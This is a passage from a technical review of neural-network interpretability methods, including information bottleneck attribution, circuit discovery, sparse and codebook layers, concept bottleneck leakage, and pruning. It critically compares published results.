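A third check tests more directly whether the heatmaps depend on the network. Schulz and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Randomizing the last layer alone reduced the similarity of the per-sample heatmaps by about 0.4 on a scale where identical images score 1. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation, another gradient method, stayed similar even when much of the network was random, although that method had scored 0.491 on the ResNet-50 tiles. A decent score on the tile test therefore does not show that a heatmap describes the network.

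These results are mainly of historical interest. They show that the method was competitive in 2020 on two convolutional networks, but provide little evidence of how it compares with newer methods on transformers.

### Activations the network never met in training

The main objection to the method is that noise puts a network into states that did not occur in training, where it may behave differently. *poking and editing the circuits*, a forum post, counts an intervention as in-distribution if the altered values are close to those the unit can take on ideal inputs. Noise can pass this test for each unit and still produce combinations of values that no image would produce. Neighbouring activations in an image classifier tend to rise and fall together, because edges and textures extend over several positions, but the noise at each position is independent of the noise at the next.

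Schulz and colleagues reply that their noise has the same mean and variance as the real activations. In an appendix, however, they concede that the mixture of signal and noise generally doesn't, because λ depends on the image. The variance is wrong even when λ is fixed. With half signal and half noise, it is 0.25σ² + 0.25σ², which is half the variance the later layers received in training. Multiplying the noise by √(1 − λ²) instead of 1 − λ would restore the variance, but not the correlations between activations. Schulz and colleagues also admit that activations aren't independent of one another, but point out that assuming independence only makes the penalty an overestimate. That is a fair answer about the number of bits, but it doesn't address how the later layers respond to activations unlike those in training.

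Judging by Schulz and colleagues' own figures, the noisy network can behave quite differently from the original. ResNet-50 normally gave the correct class for 76.0% of the images, but for 98.4% with per-sample masks at a β of 10/*k*. The loss rewards the correct class, so fitting the mask puts noise wherever the network had found evidence for a different one, which Schulz and colleagues call suppressing negative evidence. This raises accuracy without making the network better at recognising objects. If the network originally got an image wrong, the heatmap explains how it could have reached an answer that it didn't give. Fitting the mask to the class the network chose is more useful for understanding the mistake. The readout version doesn't receive the correct class for a new image, and its accuracy fell to 66.0% at the same β.

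The objection seems to apply more to high scores than to low ones. If a region contains only noise and the network still gives the right answer, then the rest of the image was enough, at least under those conditions. A high score is more ambiguous. The region may provide evidence for the class, or the network may need the signal there only because noise in its place misleads the later layers.

### Finding circuits with noise

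*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture to find circuits in language models. In one version, each attention head gets a single λ, which applies to every input for the task being studied. In a second version, each edge gets its own λ, where an edge runs from the output of an embedding, attention head or MLP layer to the input of a later head or MLP layer. The method fits all the λs together, whereas some older methods test components one at a time and can miss how they depend on each other.

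The loss adds a weighted information penalty to the KL divergence between the original model's output and the noisy model's output. Since the target is the original model's output, adjusting the λs to correct that model's mistakes does not lower the loss. This avoids the problem with the image masks that raised accuracy to 98.4%.

The penalty formula in the main text of *IBCircuit* can't be right, because it takes the logarithm of −Σ(1 − λᵢ), which is always negative. The appendix has the correct expression until the last step, which replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and a sum of squares with the square of a sum. The penalty should be the one from the image method, averaged over the components.

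After training, Bian and colleagues rank the heads or edges by λ and keep the least noisy ones as the circuit. This step loses some information. A head with a λ of 0.5 passed on half its signal during training, but the final circuit must either include the whole head or leave it out.

They tested the method mostly on the small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. One task was indirect-object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, the model is given a sentence saying that a war lasted from 1741 to "17" and has to complete the second year with two digits above 41. The baselines were ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes edges that make little difference; attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each component from gradients;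 and subnetwork probing, which learns an on-off mask.

To measure how well a circuit worked, Bian and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activations from altered inputs, such as the same sentence with other names. On the names task, small circuits from *IBCircuit* scored the right name above the wrong one by a larger margin than baseline circuits of the same size, but the baselines did better above 90 heads. On the greater-than task, *IBCircuit* roughly matched ACDC when circuits had more than 70 heads, about half the model, and did worse when they had fewer. ACDC therefore did better at the sizes where a circuit would be most useful to a person. Bian and colleagues suggest that the task is harder for their method because it has many right answers.

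The method did better with edges, beating ACDC and the edge version of attribution patching on both tasks. On the greater-than task, the KL divergence from the full model stayed below 0.15 even when very few edges remained.

Bian and colleagues also tried the names task on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and about 2.2 million edges when divided up this way. With 30,000 to 70,000 edges kept (roughly 1% to 3%), the circuits did better than those from edge attribution patching. They don't claim an advantage over EAP-IG, a refinement of that method. The experiment shows that one can fit over two million λs at once, but GPT-2 XL is small by current standards.

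Bian and colleagues raise the off-distribution objection against methods that overwrite activations with substitutes the model would rarely produce. They take the mean and variance of their own noise from real activations, but they don't show that the noisy states are any more plausible than those substitutes. The better evidence is that circuits found with artificial noise kept working when the noise was replaced with activations the model really produces on altered sentences. Someone has to design the altered sentences for this test, though the search doesn't need them.

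### Removing the noise and β

Users of either method must choose how heavily to penalize information, and their choice changes the explanation. Zhu, Jin and colleagues argue that this makes the results hard to trust in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025). They studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, and criticized M2IB, a 2023 method that adapts information bottleneck attribution to such models.

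Their main measure is the confidence drop, or how far the match score falls when only the highlighted parts of the image or caption remain. Lower is better. On ImageNet photographs, raising β from 0.01 to 0.9 increased M2IB's confidence drop from 0.84 to 2.15 for images and from 1.19 to 4.56 for text. They also object that random noise makes the heatmaps vary between runs, and that KL divergence can't be negative, so M2IB can't show that a cat's face counts against a caption about a dog.

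Their alternative, the Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB), multiplies every activation in a layer by the same λ and reduces it from 1 to 0. If *S* is the match score and *z* is an activation, its importance is

*z* × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*/∂(λ*z*) dλ

This is the activation's contribution to the change in the score between a closed layer and a fully open one. The contributions add up to the total change, and some can be negative. The formula has no β, and it has no noise because Zhu and colleagues let the noise variance shrink to zero.

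This is probably no longer an information bottleneck. Halving every activation in a noiseless network removes no information, because the next layer could double them. The formula is that of integrated gradients, a 2017 attribution method, applied to a hidden layer with zero as the starting point. That makes the results repeatable, but the scores are no longer in bits and the guarantee about unnecessary regions no longer holds. The off-distribution objection still applies, since a layer's activations don't normally all shrink together to a tenth of their size.

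Even without β, users of NIB still have to choose a layer and the number of steps used to approximate the integral. On ImageNet, NIB's confidence drop for text was 0.42 when Zhu and colleagues applied it to the ninth layer of CLIP, and 3.50 when they applied it to the fifth. On a set of web images with captions, the drop rose from 0.21 to 0.47 when they used 20 steps instead of 5. It's strange that the explanation got worse, because more steps should make the approximation more accurate.

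### A test by a rival group

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, compared M2IB and NIB with their own method. They had an interest in their own method doing well, but no obvious reason to favour either of the older ones. Both groups used the captioned web images, so their results can be compared, although their samples and settings may differ.

| Confidence drop (lower is better) | M2IB, image | NIB, image | M2IB, text | NIB, text |
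|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, main comparison | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| Zhu and colleagues, M2IB with β at 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 1.13 |

In their main comparison, Zhu and colleagues appear to have run M2IB with a β of about 0.1. With β at 0.01, M2IB had a lower confidence drop for images than NIB on all three datasets. NIB's advantage on images therefore came from the choice of β. This supports Zhu and colleagues' complaint that M2IB is sensitive to β, but not their claim that NIB is more accurate. NIB kept its large advantage on text when β changed, but M2IB did better on text in the test by Huang and colleagues.

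Huang and colleagues also measured how much each heatmap overlaps the object that a caption describes, on a scale from 0 to 100. M2IB scored 14.2, NIB 12.0, and their own method 16.3. NIB had the lower confidence drop on the same images, so the ranking depends on the measure. All the overlaps are low. As with the box test, this could mean that the heatmaps are inaccurate or that CLIP relies on parts of the image that people wouldn't choose.

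They mainly criticize how bottleneck methods handle captions that don't match the image, which are common in web data. The loss in these methods treats every image-caption pair as equally reliable, so the methods keep whatever signal best fits the caption and produce a confident heatmap even when the caption describes something that isn't there. Their own method estimates how unreliable each pair is and fits the unreliable ones less tightly. When they added errors to the captions, its overlap fell from 16.3 to 11.8, while M2IB's fell from 14.2 to 8.7 and NIB's from 12.0 to 7.1.

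## Letting only a few units, codes or named concepts through

A penalty on the number of bits doesn't restrict how a network encodes information, so even a very short code can be unreadable. Some bottlenecks restrict the encoding instead. A designer can allow only a few neurons in a layer to be active at once, make each layer build its output from a fixed list of vectors, or train a layer to predict named concepts such as "bone spur". These methods don't need added noise or an estimate of mutual information. Their units are more likely to mean something, but the designer has less control over how much information they carry.

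### Eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues used about the simplest rule possible. Each MLP layer in their transformer computes

MLP(*x*) = *V*ₒᵤₜ · TopK(ReLU(*V*ᵢₙ *x*))

where *x* is the layer's input for one token, *V*ᵢₙ contains the neurons' incoming weights and *V*ₒᵤₜ their outgoing weights. TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the others to zero. With *K* = 2, for example, activations of 0.2, 1.5, 0 and 0.9 become 0, 1.5, 0 and 0.9. The layer's output is then a sum of at most *K* known vectors, one for each active neuron.

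Training adjusts only the active neurons, so a neuron that is never in the top *K* doesn't learn. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues therefore gave new random weights to any neuron that was active on fewer than about five tokens in a million.

They trained 35 small five-layer models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The layers had between 256 and 16,384 neurons, and *K* ranged from 8 to 64, with some models left unrestricted for comparison. They used the model with 8,192 neurons per layer and a *K* of 8 for most of their analysis. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead, meaning they almost never became active, compared with 22.9% in a model twice as wide with the same *K*.

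A procedure called AutoInterp measured how understandable the neurons were, using 100 random neurons from each model. A language model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then uses only that description to decide which of 20 new passages activate the neuron. Ten of them do, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score |
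|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |

Widening the model helps a little, but most of the gain comes from limiting the number of active neurons. The difference between the sparse model and the dense model of equal width is too large to be explained by the choice of neurons, since the sparse model's 95% confidence interval starts at 0.82 and the dense model's ends at 0.72.

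The test is fairly lenient, though. Korznikov and colleagues chose the active passages in proportion to how strongly they activated the neuron, so a neuron with a second meaning at low activations could still get a high score. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone understands how the neuron affects later layers.

Korznikov and colleagues examined that second question by looking for circuits, small sets of neurons that can reproduce a single prediction. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of this probability with every other MLP neuron set to zero. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", one responds to signs that a character is hungry, and later ones make verbs such as "eat" more likely. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. One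 prompt needed 49, and another didn't reach 95% with 50.

These counts exclude the attention heads, which keep running in full, so a 12-neuron circuit does not fully explain the prediction. Some of the circuits are also only one of several ways the model can produce the same prediction. For a sentence ending in "mirror", three neurons reproduce 96% of the probability, but the model keeps about 90% of it when those three are set to zero.

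### The price of having few active neurons

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × *M*⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ × *K*⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵

where *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider cancels this out. Korznikov and colleagues take it as a sign that large interpretable models may be affordable. I'd be cautious about extending the formula that far. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for their main model, which actually had a loss of 1.466, so the error is about half the size of the effect in question. All the models are also tiny, and dead neurons become more common in the widest layers.

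Larger models provide some better evidence on how much these restrictions hurt performance. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of neurons and a small gating network that picks eight at a time from each of several groups. He also removed the ReLU, so a selected neuron's output is proportional to its input. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design predicted text about as well as or better than dense layers trained with the same amount of computation. Putting the ReLU back made predictions worse.

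However, Schug's evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, and he didn't compare its neurons with those of a dense model on a test like AutoInterp. He compared the sets of neurons that the gating network picked for different words. The set for "dog" resembled the sets for other animals, and the set for one character's name resembled those for other names, but the words whose sets were closest to that of "wore" had no obvious connection to it. The layer's calculation is simple only once the gating network has picked the neurons, so a full explanation also has to cover how it picks them.

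### What happens when a sparse layer becomes dense

This sparse model was also the starting point for the compression experiment in which each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. The dense layer had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer it imitated. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's response to a typical sparse neuron, and the count of 150 uses the same cutoff. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and the verbs that follow "they".

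The figure of 150 adds little, because if 8,192 sparse neurons each spread over 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron is shared by 160 sparse neurons on average. The more informative result is that each sparse neuron spreads over only about 20 dense neurons, when it could have spread over the whole layer. Sparse neurons that were often active together also tended to share dense neurons.

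Another experiment tested sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to break a dense layer's activations into a sparse sum of feature vectors. The true vectors are known in this model because each layer's output is already a sparse sum, so the autoencoder's vectors can be checked against them, which isn't possible in a real language model. The autoencoder recovered them poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer's full input-to-output calculation, reached 0.709. The same activations can therefore have more than one sparse description, and a method can reconstruct them well without finding the units the network uses.

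### How small activations got around an earlier limit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a gentler limit shortly before their work on toy models. They replaced the usual activation function in each MLP layer with

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each activation by its share shrinks small activations much more than large ones. For example, activations of 4, 1, 4 and 1 become roughly 2, 0, 2 and 0.

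SoLU should discourage a network from spreading a feature over many neurons. For example, a layer of 32 neurons could store a signal of length 4 as an activation of 4 in one neuron or as an activation of 1 in each of 16 neurons, with the rest at 0. SoLU reduces the single activation of 4 to about 2.6 and each activation of 1 to about 0.05, so the signal loses much more when it is spread out.

Neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a layer's activations and divides the result by their standard deviation. In blinded tests, people could then quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in standard models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

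However, layer normalisation also partly undoes the limit. In the example with 16 neurons, it turns the activations of 0.05 and 0 into 1 and −1, so later layers receive the spread-out signal at full strength. Someone looking at the activations before normalisation would probably ignore such small numbers. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features in their models were hidden this way, which may have made those features harder to interpret than before. They still thought the change was worthwhile because it let people understand more neurons in total.

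TopK prevents this, because no rescaling can restore an activation that is exactly zero. But the choice of 8 neurons out of 8,192 can still carry up to 89 bits, and the strength of each activation can carry more. The rule also doesn't prevent a network from giving a meaning to a particular combination of neurons, or from using weak and strong activations of one neuron for different purposes.

### A fixed list of codes

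Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, removed the variation in strength as well. They gave each attention head or MLP layer a codebook, which is a list of vectors learned during training. When the component produces an output, the network

1. measures the cosine similarity between the output and every code in the list,
2. picks the *k* most similar codes, and
3. passes on the sum of those codes in place of the output.

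Each code is either on or off. With *k* = 1 and a list of 10,000 codes, a component can pass on at most 13.3 bits per token. An output of 128 numbers, each rounded to 4 bits, could carry 512 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to trained models, then trained the models further on the original task, with an additional loss that kept the chosen codes close to the outputs they replaced. Picking a code from a list has no useful gradient, so they updated the chosen codes as if the picking step weren't there and left the other codes unchanged. Training only the codes worked much worse, so the method changes the network it is meant to explain.

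They first tested it on a task with a known answer. The data came from an artificial machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, each of which could lead to ten others. A small transformer had to predict the sequence of states one digit at a time.

| Codebooks | Codes active (*k*) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads only | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 1 | 63.7% |
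| Attention heads and MLP layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 128 | 95.8% |

In the model with *k* = 1 throughout, Tamkin and colleagues found codes that were active for one particular state and identified it with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Other codes stood for a particular digit after a particular state. There are 686 such cases and only 128 neurons in the layer, so the codes separated features that had to share neurons. When the code for one state was swapped with the code for another, the model's predictions changed almost entirely to those for the new state.

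This is strong evidence about what the codes do, but it comes from the least accurate model in the table, with more than a third of its transitions invalid. The models with a larger *k* performed better, but their messages combine up to 128 codes, which could be much harder to understand than one code at a time.

The same trade-off appeared with real text. With eight codes per attention head, a model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.74 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 2.41 without codebooks. The codebooks made it perform slightly worse than an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which had a loss of 2.72.

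Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, names starting with "B" and topics such as football. Forcing the football codes to be active raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. Codes also identified simple text patterns with over 30% higher precision than neurons on average, but the comparison favoured the codes because it used ones that had already looked easy to interpret. Even a code with a clear topic could be active in odd places. A code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel", perhaps because the network can store information on one token and pick it up from another.

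### Concepts that people choose in advance

With TopK and codebooks, somebody has to work out what each unit means after training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose the meanings before training. The first part of their model predicts a list of concepts from an image, and the second part predicts the target using only those concepts. For knee x-rays, the concepts were ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and the target was the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, there were 112 concepts, such as wing colour, and the target was the bird's species, out of 200.

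They compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the finished first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the loss is the error on the target plus λ times the error on the concepts.

| Training | Error in x-ray grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
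|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Predicting through concepts made the predictions somewhat worse on birds but not on x-rays. It also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that concept's value and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

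Correcting the predicted concepts doesn't always help. In an x-ray model trained jointly with a λ of 0.01, replacing all of them with the true concepts made the final predictions slightly worse. The second part of this model must have relied on information in the concept scores other than the concepts themselves.

### How extra information gets into a concept score

The first part of the model passes on a score, such as a probability of 0.03, rather than a plain yes or no. The exact value can depend on other things in the image, a problem researchers call leakage.

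Suppose a model has to tell odd digits from even ones, and its only concept is "is a 4". The data contain no 4s, so the true answer is always no and says nothing about whether a digit is odd. But the model's scores might look like this:

| Score for "is a 4" | Share of odd digits | Share of even digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 80% |

Both scores mean "almost certainly not a 4", so the concept is predicted perfectly. Yet the second part can predict "odd" whenever the score is 0.03 and be right 80% of the time. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the score adds about the target once the true concept is known. If odd and even digits are equally common, the leakage here is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

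Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They used the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" and removed all the 4s and 5s from the data. The model should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time.

They had trained the concept part first, separately from the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward passing on hints about that task. The leakage happens because a score reflects how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4". That distance depends on the digit's general shape, which helps to tell odd from even. Meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries through the data, also leaked information this way.

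Joint training makes concept scores more likely to carry information beyond their own concepts, especially if an important concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but provided concepts for only two of the numbers. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With jointly trained scores, it reached 0.999, so the two scores must also have contained information about the third number. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't fix this, because the unit often failed to learn it.

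This is the same kind of failure as the small activations that got through SoLU. In both cases the designer restricted what a unit was supposed to look like but left room for other information in its exact value. A yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, but a score, like any activation, can carry several. Training will tend to use the spare room if that improves predictions, and sometimes, as with the digits, the extra information is there even when training doesn't reward it.

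### Finding and reducing leakage

High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage, as the digit example shows. A simple check is to give the model only concepts that are irrelevant to the task and see whether it beats guessing. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this to all the concepts by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, adding concepts one by one and retraining both each time. If the predicted concepts work better than the true ones, they must contain extra information. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps to predict that a person is male.

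*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage with mutual information instead. It uses one score for extra information about the target and another for extra information that concepts carry about each other. These estimates have some of the same problems as the estimates of compression during training. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the stability of their own measure depended on which classifier they used to compute it. They tested it mostly on synthetic data.

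A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four types of concept model. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for extra information about the target, and the worst model scored 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002, but this was because it predicts the target from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain its predictions.

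The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy on tasks with irrelevant concepts back down to about 50%. When the model averaged several predictions for the same input, each one had to be rounded before averaging to prevent leakage. But rounding isn't a complete solution if there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about a digit.

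Another option is to penalize leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this and reports that leakage about the target fell from 0.208 to 0.145, so about 70% of the measured leakage remained. It also reports that the concepts became more accurate and that leakage between concepts fell, although the penalty didn't apply to that kind of leakage.

Removing leakage can also make a model less useful. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing a model to rely on the bottleneck alone can make its predictions substantially worse. In the task with three numbers, a model without leakage could not have done better than 0.875, because its two concepts were not enough. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a diagnostic. If the scores predict the target better than the true concepts do, the list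 of concepts is probably incomplete or unsuitable, and an expert can try to improve it.

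## Pruning a whole trained network

Pruning removes connections, usually from a trained network, whereas concept scores and codebooks restrict what a unit can pass on. Engineers mostly prune to save memory and computing time, and many image classifiers keep their accuracy after losing around 80% to 90% of their weights. Most experiments testing whether pruned networks are also easier to understand, because less of the network remains, found little or no improvement. A few found that people benefit when the right part of the network is sparse.

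The usual procedure is to

1. train the network,
2. score every weight by how much the network seems to need it,
3. set the lowest-scoring weights to zero and keep them there,
4. retrain the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, and
5. repeat steps 2 to 4 until accuracy starts to fall.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 64% are left after two rounds and about 11% after ten. One-shot pruning removes all the weights to be pruned in a single round, which takes less compute but tends to work slightly worse. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, removed 89% of the weights of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. After retraining, its accuracy was 66% with one-shot pruning and 68% with gradual pruning.

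### Scoring the weights

Magnitude pruning uses the absolute value of the weight as its score. This needs no data and almost no computation, but a small weight can still matter if the loss is very sensitive to it. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced around 1990, takes this sensitivity into account. Changing a weight by a small amount δ changes the loss by about *g*δ + ½*h*δ², where *g* is the slope of the loss and *h* is its curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. At the end of training the slope is close to zero. Removing a weight *w* means changing it by −*w*, so the loss should rise by about

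½*hw*²

The two scores can disagree about which of two weights to remove.

| Weight | Curvature | Magnitude score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of 0.1, which raises the loss by about 1.0, while Optimal Brain Damage removes the weight of 0.5, which raises the loss by 0.25.

Curvature takes a lot of computing power to calculate for a large language model, so newer methods work on one layer at a time. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) compares two of them with magnitude pruning. One, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its square by the average square of its input. A weight of 0.1 whose input has a typical size of 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 whose input has a typical size of 0.4 scores 0.04. Wanda's score equals the second-order score if the squared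 error in the layer's output replaces the network's loss, because the curvature is then twice the average squared input.

SparseGPT also accounts for how the inputs vary together. Suppose two inputs are always equal and their weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Their contributions cancel, so removing both weights doesn't change the output, but removing only one does. Wanda scores each weight separately, so it can't account for this. Both methods measure activations on sample text. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found in tests on 24 datasets that the choice of sample greatly affects the results.

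These methods are unstructured, meaning they remove individual weights. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, channels or attention heads, which leaves a smaller dense network that ordinary hardware can run faster. It also leaves fewer units to hold the same features, so the worry about superposition applies much more directly to structured pruning.

### Resetting the weights before retraining

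After pruning, engineers usually fine-tune the network by briefly training the remaining weights in small steps, starting from their trained values. The lottery ticket procedure (Frankle and Carbin, 2019) instead resets the remaining weights to the values they had before training, or early in training for larger networks, and then trains them again. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a dense network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on its own. Learning rate rewinding keeps the trained values but repeats the full schedule of step sizes from the original training.

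A fine-tuned network has little opportunity to change its representations, but a reset network relearns nearly everything with fewer connections. If a shortage of weights leads to clearer features, those features should therefore be more likely to appear after a reset.

### Counting readable units in ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 with the lottery ticket procedure, removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round. Their paper says they removed the weights with the "highest magnitudes", but the method they describe removes those with the lowest. They used a method called network dissection to count the units that match labelled concepts.

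Each unit in an image classifier produces a map of activations across the image. Network dissection enlarges this map to the size of the image and marks the positions where the activation is among the unit's top 0.5% across the whole dataset. For each concept, it then compares the marked pixels with the pixels labelled as that concept, dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as interpretable if this ratio is above 0.05 for at least one concept.

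For example, suppose a unit's marked area covers 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and the two overlap by 200. The ratio is 200 / (1,000 + 3,000 − 200), or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 80% of its marked area is outside the dogs. If the overlap were 150 pixels, the ratio would be 0.039 and the unit would fail. A polysemantic unit can therefore pass this fairly generous threshold.

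Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers, in three networks with different starting weights. The number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they covered stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights were left. Below that, both gradually declined, and accuracy began to fall at about the same point. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy had fallen by one percentage point. Concepts for whole objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones.

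The total number of interpretable units stayed steady, but some individual units changed. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept, so only about 56% of the original group kept their meaning. Retraining changed what many units responded to, but it didn't make more of them interpretable.

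This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the hope, that pruning unnecessary weights would reveal clear units. But it comes from one architecture, and the test only covers concepts that someone has labelled. The test also ignores connections, so cutting a unit's inputs to a tenth doesn't by itself change its score.

### Other measures of pruned image classifiers

Von Rad and Seuffert used the Mechanistic Interpretability Score (MIS), which doesn't need labelled concepts. For each unit, it compares new images with natural images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, and uses their visual similarity to predict which new images will activate the unit strongly. The score is high if the images that activate a unit look alike.

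They pruned GoogLeNet in three ways, removing single weights, whole filters or input channels. The correlation between the share of weights removed and the MIS was 0.092, which was not significant. Their results give little reason to expect a benefit at moderate levels of pruning that disappears at high ones, though a correlation could miss such a benefit.

More surprisingly, Von Rad and Seuffert found that networks pruned without retraining could still get high scores when their accuracy was about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. The score only measures whether someone can predict when a unit will be active. They give the example of a network that mainly distinguishes colours, which might have very predictable units but be useless as a classifier. In three of their retrained networks, the scores of the final units, one for each class, also had almost no correlation with the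 network's accuracy on those classes. A high MIS after pruning is therefore weak evidence that anyone can explain the network's decisions.

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, studied heatmaps instead of units. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50) and two vision transformers (ViT-B/32 and Swin) on ImageNet. They pruned each network in rounds, each time removing the 20% of weights with the lowest magnitudes and retraining with learning rate rewinding. They then used several attribution methods to make heatmaps for another set of photographs, and compared the heatmaps with outlines of the objects. They measured the share of each heatmap's total score that fell inside the outline, and the share of the *K* highest-scoring pixels that did, where *K* is the number of pixels in the outline.

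ResNet18 had a "sweet spot", where accuracy and the heatmap scores improved together, at 15% sparsity, and ResNet50 had one at 25.8%. Swin had a partial one at 50%, where one of the scores got worse, and ViT-B/32 had none. In the convolutional networks, the heatmap scores stayed stable or rose as heavier pruning reduced accuracy. In the transformers, the scores mostly fell along with accuracy, although some held up.

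The sweet spots are weak evidence that pruning helps. With four networks, many levels of sparsity and several heatmap methods, a few combinations would probably improve by chance. The box test is also a problem here, because a heatmap can cover the object without showing how the network uses it. When Cassano and colleagues pruned ResNet50, for example, its answer for a photograph of a fish changed from sturgeon to chameleon and then to Komodo dragon, while the heatmaps increasingly highlighted the scaly skin and the pattern of the net. Scales are part of the fish, so a heatmap that highlights them can score well even when the network's answer is wrong.

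### How the tangle survives

Pruning scores measure how much the loss, or the output of a layer, depends on a weight. They don't measure whether the weight's unit has one meaning or several. Suppose two neurons share 100 inputs, two of which carry features A and B. The first neuron computes 0.71A + 0.71B and the second 0.71A − 0.71B, and the weights from the other 98 inputs are all around 0.01. Later layers can recover A from the sum of the two neurons and B from the difference.

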